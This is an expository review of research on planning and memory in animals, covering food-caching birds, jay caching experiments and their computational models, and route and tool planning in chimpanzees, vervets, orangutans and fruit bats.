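The three categories differ significantly in hippocampal size (F = 17.6, p = 0.0015) and account for about 83% of the variation between species. Nearly all of that comes from the specialists, whose hippocampi are about twice as large as the others'. Intermediate storers hardly differ from birds that store nothing, so a moderate amount of storing seems to require little extra tissue. The analysis counts each species as an independent case, although close relatives may have inherited a large hippocampus from the same ancestor.

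The claim about memory has less support. Healy (2022), in *Adding the neuro to cognition*, reviews many experiments, some her own, in which storers and non-storers had to remember where food was. Storers often did slightly better, but the difference was not often statistically significant. Their clearest advantage was that their memories lasted longer. Biegler, McGregor and colleagues, in *A larger hippocampus is associated with longer-lasting spatial memory*, found that coal tits, which store food, remembered locations for longer than great tits, which do not. The coal tits were no better at remembering many locations or at telling close ones apart.

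A large hippocampus could also be a result of storing food rather than an adaptation for it. Healy cites experiments in which the hippocampus grew as young birds gained experience of storing, though Lucas and colleagues note that attempts to produce such growth in adults had failed. *Seasonal changes in the hippocampal formation of hoarding and non-hoarding tits* reports that the hippocampus also changes with the seasons in tits that do not store food, so storing cannot be the only thing that alters it.

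Healy, de Kort and Clayton defended neuroecology in *The hippocampus, spatial memory and food hoarding* (2005), arguing that knowledge of natural history had improved understanding of how species differ and led to new predictions. Macphail himself accepted, in *The role of the avian hippocampus in spatial memory* (2002), that storers have a selectively enlarged hippocampus. It remains unclear how much better their memory is than that of non-storers. Species differ in so many ways that comparing them may never settle this, and many researchers now compare birds of a single species instead.

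### Selection on memory in mountain chickadees

Vladimir Pravosudov, of the University of Nevada, Reno, and his colleagues first compared black-capped chickadees from Alaska and Colorado. The Alaskan birds stored more food, recovered a greater share of it and had a larger hippocampus. Later work found a similar gradient from Alaska to Kansas, even in birds raised in captivity, so a harder life in the wild is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

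Mountain chickadees in the Sierra Nevada show the same pattern over a much shorter distance. Birds at high elevations face harsher winters and rely more on stored food. They learn locations better than birds lower down, and their hippocampi are larger, with more and bigger neurons. The two groups still interbreed to some extent. *Small scale, elevation- and environmental-related differences in life history strategies*, a 2025 paper on these birds, notes that strong selection can maintain local differences despite such mixing. It also suggests that high-elevation parents may produce larger nestlings partly because this helps the nestlings' brains develop, so upbringing may contribute to the differences.

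In *Natural Selection and Spatial Cognition in Wild Food-Caching Mountain Chickadees*, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2019) looked for natural selection on spatial memory. They fitted wild chickadees with tiny electronic tags and put out groups of feeders that detect the tags. Each bird could get food from only one feeder in a group, and the researchers measured how well it had learned the location by counting the wrong feeders it tried before going to the right one. In a study that followed hundreds of birds, better learners were more likely to survive their first winter, according to a university report, *Natural selection and spatial memory link shown in mountain chickadee research* (2019).

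The advantage continues after the first winter. *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees* (2024) reports that, among 227 chickadees tested and tracked over their lifespans, those with better spatial learning and memory lived longer. Good memory may also bring more offspring. *What's in a mate?* reports that females lay more eggs when their mates have better spatial abilities, in years with good breeding conditions.

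These are correlations, and a chickadee in good health might both learn faster and survive better. The feeder test also lacks a non-spatial comparison like the colour test that Olson and colleagues gave their corvids. Selection might therefore favour good learners in general, and the feeder test would measure only the spatial part of their ability.

The genetic evidence makes a specific effect on spatial memory more likely. *The genetic basis of spatial cognitive variation in a food-caching bird* (Branch, Semenov and colleagues, 2022) found that differences in chickadees' spatial memory performance were associated with differences across the genome. Many genes seem to contribute, and those with the strongest associations are involved in the development and function of the hippocampus. The genetic link matters because natural selection can change a trait over generations only if some of its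 variation is inherited.

The result may not hold for other food-storing birds. *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird* (2025) reports a contrasting result for the toutouwai, a New Zealand robin that evolved food storing independently. Toutouwai hide invertebrates for hours or days and can catch large prey even in the coldest months. Forgetting a cache probably does them little harm, so selection on their memory may be weaker.

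A bird with a strong memory for an old location may be slow to learn a new one. Researchers test this with reversal learning, in which they move the reward after the bird has learned where it is. In 2017 Croston and colleagues reported that mountain chickadees from the harsher, higher elevation were less flexible than birds from lower down. This fits the idea that a strong memory reduces flexibility, but the two populations differ in other ways, and the result does not establish that the individuals with the best memories are the least flexible.

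Studies of corvids give the idea little support. When experimenters repeatedly switched which colour or place was rewarded, pinyon jays made fewer errors than nutcrackers or scrub-jays. A species can evidently depend on stored food and still relearn quickly. Brodin suspects a broader trade-off in parids, because brain tissue uses so much energy that a small bird can enlarge only part of its brain. Great tits, which do not store food, do better than storing species at solving problems, controlling impulses and learning by watching others.

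### How the brain records a cache

Recordings from single neurons have begun to show what happens in the hippocampus when a bird hides food. A research talk listed on World Wide's *Ethological Needs* describes recordings from tufted titmice, food-storing relatives of chickadees. Like rats, titmice have place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In a bird that does not store food, neurons' firing carried less information about location.

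Place cells alone would make a poor record of caches, because a bird passes the same spot many times without hiding anything there, and two caches may be only centimetres apart. Chettih and colleagues (2024) recorded from chickadees as they hid and recovered seeds. Besides place-cell activity, they found that each time a bird made a cache, a small proportion of its hippocampal neurons fired in a brief pattern unique to that event. The patterns for neighbouring caches were no more alike than those for distant ones. When the bird came back for a seed, the pattern from that cache briefly reappeared. The researchers compared these patterns to barcodes because each one identifies a single event.

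*Why might animals remember?* cites this work among the evidence that memory for caches depends on the hippocampus. The recordings alone show only that the patterns accompany hiding and recovery. Stronger evidence comes from chickadees with a damaged hippocampus, which still store food and search for it but find it no more often than expected by chance (Sherry, 1999, *Adaptive specialisations of memory in birds*).

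### Remembering and planning

The damaged chickadees also show that a bird can store food without being able to remember where it put it. The cause of the storing must therefore lie at least partly outside the specialised memory, and we can learn little about that cause from evidence that selection has shaped the memory.

A bird's memory for its caches does not show whether it plans, or whether any planning it does is specialised. Suppose that two nutcrackers both remember 7,000 caches perfectly. One flies to the nearest cache whenever it is hungry. The other leaves the caches on snow-free slopes until last, because it will need them when deep snow has buried the rest. Only the second bird plans, yet both would get perfect scores in every test of cache memory. The second bird's planning might be a narrow mechanism for managing stores, or it might be a general ability that the bird can apply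 to seeds because it knows where they are.

Even the memory used to find caches may be simpler than it looks. Smulders and colleagues concluded that coal tits find their caches mostly through familiarity, a sense of having come across something before, rather than recollection, in which an animal retrieves details of a past event. A bird can recover a seed because a patch of bark seems familiar, without remembering hiding the seed or imagining eating it.

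In humans, memory and foresight seem to share brain mechanisms. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, describe Clive Wearing, a musician who lost his hippocampus to a virus and can neither remember his past nor imagine his future. They warn against assuming that the avian hippocampus works in the same way, so its enlargement in food-storing birds may be evidence of specialised memory but not of specialised foresight. The bird hippocampus does not appear to receive comparable input from the higher brain areas that combine information from several senses, and it may process its input differently. Evidence of foresight has to come from how a bird uses its memory, such as whether a jay changes what it hides, and where, to suit a need it does not yet have.

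## Whether jays hide food by foresight or by a caching rule

Raby and colleagues designed their breakfast experiment to test whether jays provide for a need they do not yet have. For six days, eight scrub-jays spent the first two hours of each morning in one of two compartments. One compartment always had food in the morning and the other never did, but the birds could eat freely for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening they had their first and only chance to hide food in both compartments. On average they put about 16 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5 in the other (p = 0.02), according to the 2026 review *Time in mind*. In a second experiment, one compartment had peanuts in the mornings and the other had kibble, and the jays hid more of each food in the compartment that had lacked it.

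The result challenged the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that only humans can act for a need they do not currently feel. Suddendorf, a sceptic, told the science writer Susan Milius in 2007 that the experiment was the first test "to make a strong case". He cautioned that it did not show that jays imagine the future as people do, and Nicola Clayton, one of the experimenters, agreed. Researchers have since proposed three procedures a jay might follow.

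### Foresight, learning at recovery and compensation

If jays use foresight, they start from memories of what food there was on particular mornings, and where and when it was available. A jay hiding food would use these memories to predict where it will be and what food it will lack there, then hide that food in that place.

Scrub-jays seem to have the memory this requires. In a 1998 experiment, they hid peanuts and wax worms, which they prefer. Jays that had learned that worms rot searched for worms after 4 hours but for peanuts after 124 hours. The experimenters had removed all the food before the test, so the birds could not have smelled it. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, report an experiment that replicated this finding.

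In *Episodic memory in animals?*, Zentall (2025) points out that an animal may know a fact without remembering the event behind it, as people know when and where the Declaration of Independence was signed. A jay might simply know that its worms are no longer fresh. This distinction matters more for claims about mental time travel than for claims about planning, because a bird that knows a room has no breakfast could use that knowledge to decide where to hide food.

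If jays instead learn when they return to a cache, what a bird finds there reminds it of hiding the food. A good result makes it more likely to do the same again, and a bad one makes it less likely. The bird can then repeat what worked without considering the future.

Learning at recovery can explain the results of experiments with several rounds of hiding and recovery. Researchers have fed jays one food until they tired of it, then let them hide food that they would recover when they wanted something different. In the first round, scrub-jays hid less of the food they had just tired of. In the second and third rounds, after recovering their first caches, they switched to hiding the food they would want at recovery, as we would expect if they were learning from the result. But learning at recovery cannot explain the breakfast experiment, in which the birds hid food in the compartments once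 and had never recovered any there.

The third procedure, compensatory caching, can explain why jays stock the room where they got no breakfast. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays tend to hide a food in places where they have not come across it. This requires only experience of which foods occur where. Each encounter with a food makes that place less attractive as a store for it, so the bird hides more of it elsewhere. A jay with this tendency would stock the room even if it had no expectation about the next morning.

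Such a rule could be useful in the wild, because a thief that raids one place for one kind of food would miss the rest. American crows have carried walnuts up to two kilometres before hiding them, and observers never saw the crows hide any near the fruiting trees.

Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) note in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* that learning at recovery and compensatory caching can together explain all the earlier results, although neither can do so alone. A jay could well use both. Foresight would explain all the results with a single mechanism, but a more complicated one.

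### The weight rule in three compartments

Amodio and colleagues turned compensatory caching into a rule about weights. For each food, a jay gives every possible hiding place a weight, w, and hides more where the weight is higher. With three compartments and no experience of the food in any of them, the weights are equal:

w_A = w_B = w_C

If the bird then finds the food in A, that weight falls:

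w_A < w_B = w_C

The rule specifies only the order of the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each location's weight starts at 1 and halves each time the bird encounters the food there, and the bird divides its caches in proportion to the weights. After one encounter in A, the weights for A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 1. A bird with 25 nuts would hide 5 in A and 10 in each of the others. If it next found the food in B, the weights would be 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and it would hide half the nuts in C.

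In the breakfast experiment, foresight and the weight rule lead to the same behaviour, because the place that had lacked food in the past was also the place where the bird should expect to lack it. Amodio and colleagues separated the two by making past visits a misleading guide to the next one. Each jay visited three compartments in turn, on a three-day cycle, while the food alternated daily between two kinds. After nine days, the bird had met one food twice and the other once in every compartment. The next visit to each compartment would bring the food that had been rarer there.

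| Compartment | Visited on days | Foods found, in order | Food due at the next visit | Foresight: hide more | Weight rule: hide more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 4, 7 | X, Y, X | Y | X | Y |
| Second | 2, 5, 8 | Y, X, Y | X | Y | X |
| Third | 3, 6, 9 | X, Y, X | Y | X | Y |

With the invented numbers, the weights for food X end at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so half of X should go into the second compartment. The weights for Y end at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, so 40% of Y should go into each of the first and third compartments and 20% into the second. A jay with foresight should do the reverse. If it looked ahead only to the next day, it should put X in the first compartment.

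### What the Eurasian jays did

The first experiment tested nine Eurasian jays at Cambridge. Each morning, the mildly hungry birds visited the compartments for 15 minutes and found either peanuts or macadamia nuts. The experimenters ground the nuts to powder so that the birds could eat but not hide them. Three hours after the ninth visit, each bird received whole peanuts and macadamia halves and could hide them in trays of sand in all three compartments.

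Only six birds reached that stage. Two others would not eat both powders, and the experimenters stopped testing a third because it became agitated. Of the six, one hid nothing and another hid a single item, so nearly all the evidence came from four birds.

Amodio and colleagues compared 13 statistical models of how the jays distributed their caches. For each model M, they calculated the probability of the observed counts n, averaged over all the caching rates r that the model allowed:

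P(n | M) = ∫ P(n | r) P(r | M) dr

The foresight models allowed only rates in the order that foresight predicts, and the weight-rule models allowed only the opposite order. Other models assumed no preference between compartments or allowed a preference in any direction. Scaling the results to add up to 1 gives each model's posterior probability, which measures its support relative to the others.

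A model in which each bird had its own favourite food but no favourite compartment had a posterior probability of 0.997, compared with 0.0014 for the best foresight model and 0.00001 for the best weight-rule model. Even the foresight model's lead over the weight-rule model depended on one bird, Lisbon, who hid seven items in exactly the pattern that foresight predicts. Without Lisbon, the weight-rule model came out slightly ahead, at 0.0002 against 0.00008.

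Amodio and colleagues suspected that two foods and three places had been too much to keep track of. In a simpler second experiment, for which they registered the design in advance, jays found either powder of their preferred nut or an empty bowl on alternate days. One of the original nine had died, leaving eight. Of these, one did not complete the familiarisation and another squeezed through a gap into the wrong compartment on the last training day. The remaining six hid these numbers of nuts:

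| Bird | Bowl on day 1 | First compartment | Second | Third | Foresight | Weight rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Full | 3 | 2 | 2 | Fewest in second | Most in second |
| Caracas | Full | 8 | 7 | 7 | Fewest in second | Most in second |
| Quito | Full | 9 | 8 | 8 | Fewest in second | Most in second |
| Wellington | Empty | 1 | 0 | 1 | Most in second | Fewest in second |
| Rome | Empty | 6 | 3 | 7 | Most in second | Fewest in second |
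| Lisbon | Empty | 0 | 1 | 7 | Most in second | Fewest in second |

An even spread across the compartments again explained the counts best, with a posterior probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the weight rule and 0.002 for foresight. The three birds whose caches at least partly fitted the weight rule had all started with an empty bowl. The three that started with a full bowl spread their nuts almost equally, which does not support the rule. Lisbon, who had hidden food as if by foresight in the first experiment, did not do so again.

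The experiments are good evidence against a large effect of either kind in this setting. They could easily have missed a smaller one, since each had only six birds and tested each bird once. The training may also have been too short. These jays spent 45 minutes in each compartment over the nine days, while the scrub-jays had spent two hours there every time. These jays could also see other jays using the same compartments, which the scrub-jays could not.

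Wild jays are unlikely to meet a food that comes and goes on a two-day cycle across places they visit on a three-day cycle. A jay might foresee that a room will be empty if it always is, and still fail to work out this timetable. Amodio and colleagues point out that neither hypothesis specifies how much information a bird can handle or how much experience it needs. Researchers can therefore always blame a failure on the difficulty of the task, and they need to make both hypotheses more precise before they can test them properly.

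The failure probably does not mean that Eurasian jays lack the necessary memory. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding of information* (2024) reports that they can recall details of an event that was unimportant when it happened.

### Canada jays and other repeat tests

Canada jays live year-round in the forests of northern North America and depend on stored food in winter. Robert Martin and colleagues gave them a version of the breakfast test in *No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021). The birds cached food where it was usually available, the opposite of what the scrub-jays had done.

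This result counts against both foresight and the weight rule, because either would have led the jays to cache in the place without food. Learning at recovery does not predict it either if, as in the original test, the birds had no chance to recover caches from those places beforehand. The jays may have been drawn to a place they associated with food and hidden things there because they spent their time there. The study had only six birds, and a small sample can easily miss a real difference, but it is a less convincing explanation for a difference in the opposite direction.

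Canada jays store food in ways that help them survive the winter. In *Food Caching Decisions in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Martin found that captive birds preferred to hide food in conifers, which help preserve it. They also changed how they protected their caches according to the risk of theft, and adjusted the nutrients they stored towards particular targets. Yet the same birds failed to prepare for a predictable shortage in the near future. Evolved preferences for certain sites and nutrients could produce this combination more easily than a general ability to foresee needs.

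Other findings about clever caching have also been hard to repeat. According to eLife's *Are jays as smart as they seem?*, earlier studies had reported that Eurasian jays hid food behind an opaque barrier when another jay was watching, and chose to hide food that the watcher had already eaten its fill of. In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* (2021), seven jays did not hide a significantly larger share of their food out of view when the watcher wanted it than when it did not (p = 0.21). The evidence that scrub-jays remember what they hid, where and when has held up better than the claims about how jays use that knowledge.

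### Simulated jays

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, tested whether simple learning could explain all the results. They coded the procedures of 28 published experiments and ran groups of simulated jays through them.

The main model, the Plastic Caching Model, is a small neural network with three parts. The first tracks the bird's hunger for each food. The second records which food is in which tray, and this record moves through a series of layers as the days pass, so its position shows how old the cache is. The third holds the caching weights, which help determine how readily the bird hides a given food in a given tray.

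The layers can reproduce the results of one of the most demanding memory experiments. Scrub-jays hid crickets and peanuts in a different tray on each of three days. On the fourth and fifth days they returned to the first two trays and found that their three-day-old crickets had decayed. On the sixth day they searched the third tray less for crickets, although they had never found a bad one there. In the model, finding decayed crickets weakens the network's response to the layer for crickets of that age. The simulated bird therefore avoids them in the third tray too, without imagining what it would find.

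The caching weights change in two ways. One is a form of learning at recovery. When the bird inspects a tray, the network reactivates the connections that it used when hiding the food, and the outcome then changes their weight w:

- Food gone: Δw = −α₁w
- Food spoiled: Δw = −α₂w
- Food fresh: Δw = α₃p(1 − w)

Here p is the bird's current preference for eating that food, and the α values set how fast the bird learns. If w is 0.5 and α₁ is 0.2, three visits to emptied sites reduce w to 0.5 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.26. If α₃ is 0.5 and p is 0.8, one fresh item raises w from 0.5 to 0.7.

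In one experiment that the model reproduced, jays could hide worms in tray A while a clear cover blocked tray B. Before the jays returned, the experimenters moved some birds' worms from A to B. After two rounds, those birds preferred to hide worms in B, and birds whose worms had stayed in place preferred A. In the simulation, failed searches lowered the weight of A for the birds whose worms had been moved, and successful searches raised it for the others.

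The other change is a version of compensatory caching. While the bird is very hungry for a food, the weight for hiding that food in a tray it can see rises towards 1:

dw/dt = (1 − w)/τ

If w starts at 0.2 and τ is 240 minutes, two hours of hunger in a room would raise w for that room to about 0.51, and three such mornings would raise it to about 0.82. For a room where the bird had eaten, w would stay near 0.2, so the bird would later store food in the room where it had gone without breakfast. The same rule can also explain the test with two foods. A jay full of peanuts may still be hungry for kibble, so the weight for kibble rises in the peanut room.

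For comparison, Brea and colleagues built a model of foresight, the Planning-By-Replay Model. It keeps a list of past events, including the trays, hunger levels and outcomes involved. Before hiding food, the simulated bird finds the points in the list that best match its recent experience and replays events forward from there. It favours trays where, in the replay, it was hungry or found fresh food, and avoids trays where the food had gone or spoiled.

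The foresight model did no better than the Plastic Caching Model. The Plastic Caching Model reproduced the main statistical results 48–55% of the time with as many simulated birds as in the real experiments, and 85–90% of the time with ten times as many. Freezing its caching weights made it worse only at reproducing the 11 experiments on planning, and removing its memory as well made it worse at reproducing those on memory.

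These results show that jays could have produced most of the published findings without looking ahead, but not that they did. Brea and colleagues fitted the models separately to almost every experiment. When they tried to fit all 28 with one set of values, the models could not capture how much the results varied between experiments. For the breakfast planning test, they had only five measured quantities to fit, far fewer than the model's adjustable values. Any model this flexible, including the foresight model, can match so few numbers fairly easily.

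If the Plastic Caching Model is correct, an exact repeat of a typical jay experiment, with a realistic sample size, would fail to replicate the main result about half the time. Brea and colleagues suggest that chance may account for the failed replication with Canada jays, although it would not readily explain why the birds favoured the wrong compartment.

The model may fit the Eurasian jays better. Their visits lasted 15 minutes, and with the same invented values, one hungry visit would raise a weight from 0.2 to 0.25 and two would raise it to 0.29. So small a difference would be unlikely to show up in six birds, so this version of compensatory caching predicts an almost even spread. A repeat with two-hour visits would be a fairer test. Brea and colleagues also propose a new experiment that should distinguish their two models with a moderate number of birds.

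An earlier simulation offers a simple explanation for another apparent case of foresight. Scrub-jays that have hidden food in front of another bird often move it later, when they are alone, as if to prevent a theft. In *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'*, van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012) simulated a bird that hid and re-hid more food under stress. Being watched was stressful, so the virtual bird moved its food and later misremembered where it was. Failing to find the food caused more stress and more moving. The virtual bird reproduced the jays' pattern without remembering that anyone had watched it. This explanation predicts that jays should also move more food if an experimenter secretly removes some of their caches, so it could be proved wrong more easily than one that adds a new rule for each result.

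### What each explanation would mean for general planning

If compensatory caching explains the breakfast experiment, the behaviour is an adaptive specialization rather than planning. The jay would store food for the morning because its ancestors survived better when they spread their food across different places.

If a jay learns from the results when it recovers its food, that would not be planning either. The learning could be general, but the memory that connects those results with what the bird did days earlier would be specialised.

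If jays hide food because they foresee what they will have for breakfast, they are planning, and the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is wrong. But Premack could still be right that each animal skill serves a single goal. The caching experiments gave the birds no way to prepare except by hiding food, so the results could not show whether jays can plan for anything else.

The same design could test whether jays plan for needs other than food. One compartment might be cold every morning instead of empty of food, and in the evening the jays could carry in material that they had learned would keep them warm. Neither a food-caching rule nor foresight limited to food would lead a jay to take the material to the cold compartment, but a general planner should take it there on the first evening. Failure would be harder to interpret, because jays do not naturally store bedding and might not think of moving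 it.

So far, experiments on jays provide little evidence for general planning. Learning at recovery can explain the results of the experiments with repeated rounds. It cannot explain the breakfast experiment, but that experiment involved eight birds of one species, and the same pattern did not appear in related tests of two other jay species.

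## Planning routes and tools while foraging in the wild

Wild primates and bats can prepare for a later meal by choosing where to go, when to leave, where to sleep and what to carry. These choices might be evidence of planning outside food caching, but field researchers can rarely control what an animal has already seen, smelled or learned.

An animal that walks straight to a distant fruit tree may remember the tree, smell the fruit or just keep walking until it finds food. *What animals do not do or fail to find* (Janmaat, 2019) describes a way to distinguish memory from sensory cues. Janmaat's team recorded when wild chimpanzees looked up into trees to check for fruit. The sight or smell of fruit could not have prompted 38% of these checks, because the trees had none. The chimpanzees were more likely to check empty trees if they belonged to species whose trees tend to fruit at the same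 time, for which a search more often succeeds.

The chimpanzees evidently expected to find food in certain places, but they could have done so without planning a route. A route through several places counts as planned only if the animal chooses its first move partly because of where that move will leave it for the later ones.

### Good routes without planning

Suppose an animal stands at 0 on a line, with equal amounts of food at 1, −1.5 and 4. If it always goes to the nearest remaining food, it travels 1 unit to the right, 2.5 units back to −1.5 and 5.5 units to 4, for a total of 9 units. If it starts with the slightly more distant food at −1.5, it collects the rest in one sweep to the right and travels only 1.5 + 2.5 + 3 = 7 units.

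To find the better route, the animal would have to compare routes covering all three visits. If it looked only two visits ahead, it would still go to 1 first, because going to 1 and then −1.5 takes 3.5 units and every other pair takes at least 4. It would then travel 9 units in total.

However, an animal that takes the 7-unit route may not have compared it with any other. When all the food is on a line, the shortest route always starts at the nearer end and runs to the other, so an animal with the rule "start at the nearer end" would choose the same route as a perfect planner. Rules such as this one and "go to the nearest food" are heuristics, which often give a good result without any comparison of whole routes. To detect planning, researchers need layouts in which the best route differs from the ones that likely heuristics produce.

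In a 2014 review, *Death of the (Traveling) Salesman*, the primatologist Charles Janson found no clear evidence that primates plan routes several steps ahead. The existing evidence conflicted, and suggested planning for two or three future goals at most. Captive vervet monkeys seemed to plan three steps ahead in a 1997 experiment, but it involved only four monkeys and 26 trials. Janson suspected that the monkeys were simply avoiding the researchers, who stood near the food.

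Teichroeb and Smeltzer (2018), in *Vervet monkey (Chlorocebus pygerythrus) behavior in a multi-destination route*, tested wild vervets on a larger problem. They arranged six feeding platforms in a Z shape in a clearing in Uganda and put a slice of banana on each. A monkey could visit the platforms in 720 different orders. From every starting point, the shortest route differed from the nearest-first route, in which a monkey always goes to the nearest remaining platform. Seventeen monkeys completed a total of 615 trials in which a single monkey visited all six platforms without competition. They took the shortest route in 26% of these trials and the nearest-first route in 55%.

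At either end of the Z, a monkey faced much the same choice as the animal on the line. One platform was 3.9 metres away and another was 4 metres. By going to the farther one first, the monkey could finish in 16.9 metres, while the nearest-first route was 21.5 metres long.

| Starting platform | Extra distance on the nearest-first route | Trials on the nearest-first route | Trials on the shortest route |
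|---|---|---|---|
| Either end of the Z | 4.55 m | 94 | 90 |
| Either corner | 4.39 m | 211 | 63 |
| Either middle platform | 1.67 m | 33 | 7 |

The monkeys relied less on the nearest-first route where it wasted more distance. Teichroeb and Smeltzer suggest that most vervets can plan but do so only when a heuristic would waste too much effort. The figures support this only weakly, because the largest change in route choice is between the corners and the ends, where the wasted distance differs by just 16 centimetres. A simpler explanation is that monkeys at the ends could not tell 3.9 metres from 4 and chose between the two platforms roughly at random, which would put many of them on the shortest route by chance.

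Two monkeys did better than the rest. An adult male took the shortest route in 55% of his trials, but he improved with practice from both ends of the Z, so he may have learned which first move led to a shorter trip. An adult female took it in 42% of her trials, starting early on. Starting from the corners, most monkeys went straight along a line of four platforms and had to come all the way back for one they had left behind, but she often collected that one first. She is the best candidate for a planner in the experiment, though she completed only about thirty trials.

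### Choosing tomorrow's destination

Choosing one destination in advance is easier than putting six in order, and the field evidence for it is stronger. In a study published in 2014, Janmaat and three colleagues followed five female chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast for 275 days in periods when fruit was scarce. Many animals eat figs, so ripe fig trees empty quickly. The females left their sleeping nests earlier when they were going to eat figs, but only when the figs were far away, so they reached distant figs at about the same time of day as nearby ones. According to the Max Planck Society's *The early chimp gets the fig*, they set off before sunrise on a fifth of the mornings when they went to eat figs, even though leopards hunt on the forest floor and all the females had young.

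If excitement about figs made chimpanzees leave early, it should do so for nearby figs as well as distant ones. If the females instead left at random times, and those that left late ate something else because the figs were gone, they should have visited some stripped fig trees on the way to their other breakfasts, but they did not. They also travelled faster towards figs than towards other food. The analysis accounted for temperature and other factors that earlier field studies had linked to when primates leave their sleeping sites.

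The females might also have learned from experience when to leave for a particular tree. Janmaat considers this unlikely because they slept in a different place 98% of the time and a fig tree was empty after an average of 1.9 feeding visits, so they could seldom repeat a trip. They could still have learned a broader rule, such as "leave early for distant figs", from disappointments at many trees. But to apply that rule, a chimpanzee must know before it leaves which tree it is going to and roughly how far away that tree is, so it would still be planning in the sense used here, though only for food.

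Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, point out that research on animal planning has mostly looked for preparation for a need the animal does not yet feel. A chimpanzee setting out at dawn may already be hungry, so its choice of nest site the evening before is more informative. The females' nests were more in line with the next morning's feeding site when they ate figs there than when they ate other food. This pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the distance travelled between the evening and morning feeding sites, which makes it less likely that the chimpanzees had simply run out of daylight on the way to a fig tree. However, a chimpanzee may go to bed hungry when fruit is scarce, so its choice of nest site could also reflect a need it already feels.

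Male Sumatran orangutans indicate their direction of travel in advance. Mature males with wide cheek pads make long calls that carry for more than a kilometre, facing one way throughout each call. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* (van Schaik, Damerius and Isler, 2013) compared the direction of 1,169 calls by 15 males with the direction the males travelled afterwards. If the two directions were unrelated, the angle between them would average 90°. For 41 unprompted calls made at bedtime, the median angle on the following day stayed between about 50° and 70° and was significantly below 90° until four in the afternoon.

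A male that kept going the way he had been heading would produce the same result. To rule this out, van Schaik and colleagues looked at 18 evening calls that pointed more than 45° away from the male's most recent direction of travel. These calls did not predict his direction significantly better than chance the next morning, but they did from noon until three. The researchers explain this by saying that males first make a detour to eat and then resume their course. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from hourly tests on at most 18 days, with no correction for the number of tests. Also, one dominant male made 30 of the 41 evening calls.

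The males may also have been calling towards something that attracted them, such as a good feeding area, and gone there the next day because it still attracted them. They would need to remember the place, but they would not be calling to influence what happened the next day. The calls did influence females. In 13 cases where a female had heard an evening call, she tended to set off the next morning towards the place it had come from. Whether males call to produce this effect is unknown.

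Van Schaik and colleagues also argue against Premack's claim that each animal skill serves a single goal. Captive apes save tools to get food, and wild orangutans seem to plan journeys for a social purpose, so the researchers conclude that apes' planning is not tied to one goal. This would refute Premack only if apes use the same mechanism in both cases. An orangutan might use a navigation mechanism to keep to a course and a different mechanism to save a tool.

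Lee Harten, Yossi Yovel and colleagues held fruit bats from Tel Aviv University's free-ranging colony indoors for between a day and a week (*Time-mapping and future-oriented behavior in free-ranging wild fruit bats*, 2024). After one day, the bats went back to the trees they had visited the night before. After a week, the older bats avoided trees that had stopped bearing fruit in the meantime. Yovel told EcoWatch that bats remember how long it has been since they visited a tree.

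A bat would usually do well to return to the last place that had food. *Spatial memory obviates following behaviour in an information centre* reports that fruit bats in northern Israel go back to the same few trees for weeks. The older bats' behaviour after a week indoors rules out this simple rule for them, but they might follow a slightly more complex one, in which their attraction to a tree fades with time, and fades faster for the kinds of tree that they have learned carry fruit only briefly. The simulated jays avoided old crickets in much the same way, without looking ahead. The bats' speed is better evidence of planning. Tel Aviv University's *Can Bats Think Ahead of Time?* reports that they flew faster when their first tree of the night was farther away. This suggests that they had chosen the tree before they left, although, like the chimpanzees that departed early, they were planning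 for only one meal.

### Tools for termites and beds for cold nights

Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, eat termites from two kinds of nest. At a nest above ground, they push a flexible plant stem into a hole and pull it out with termites attached. At an underground nest, they must first make a tunnel with a stout stick. Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023), in *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, used video to trace where the chimpanzees got 337 tools, including these:

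| Tool | Number seen | Brought to the site | Supply at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing stem | 239 | 190 | Preferred plants often some metres away |
| Stout stick for underground nests | 42 | 8 | Old sticks last for weeks or months |
| Twig for clearing a hole | 18 | 0 | Plentiful |
| Leaf sponge for drinking | 14 | 0 | Leaves within arm's reach |

The chimpanzees mostly brought the tools they were least likely to find at the nest. They never brought a stout stick to a nest above ground, where it would have been useless, and seven times they brought both tools to an underground nest. If they had been carrying tools in case they came across termites, the tools should not have matched the type of nest so well.

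The chimpanzees could have made the same match by seeing a nest and then picking a stem. The data do not exclude this, because the cameras covered only a small area around each nest and usually did not record chimpanzees collecting their tools. The nearest suitable plants were about six metres away on average, close enough for many chimpanzees to have seen the nest first. However, a few clips show them arriving with tools from places where the nest was out of sight.

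Even a chimpanzee that picks a stem out of sight of the nest may have learned only to associate stems with termites. Van Schaik and colleagues make this point about chimpanzees that carry stones to nut trees, since an animal on its way to the nuts may already want them. But a simple association does not as easily explain why Taï chimpanzees prefer heavy stones when the nut-cracking site is near and lighter ones when it is farther away. That choice depends on a journey they have not yet made, although they could have learned from experience that heavy stones are tiring to carry far.

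All these cases, except perhaps the orangutans', concern food. Chimpanzees also build a new nest to sleep in each evening, which helps keep them warm. Preparing it for a cold night that has not yet begun would be planning for warmth rather than food. Al-Razi, Muhayeyezu and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal adaptation and the potential anticipation of overnight weather*, found that chimpanzees in a cool mountain forest in Rwanda built deeper nests on colder nights. In 9 of 14 comparisons, statistical models based on the weather later that night explained the nests better than models based on the weather during building.

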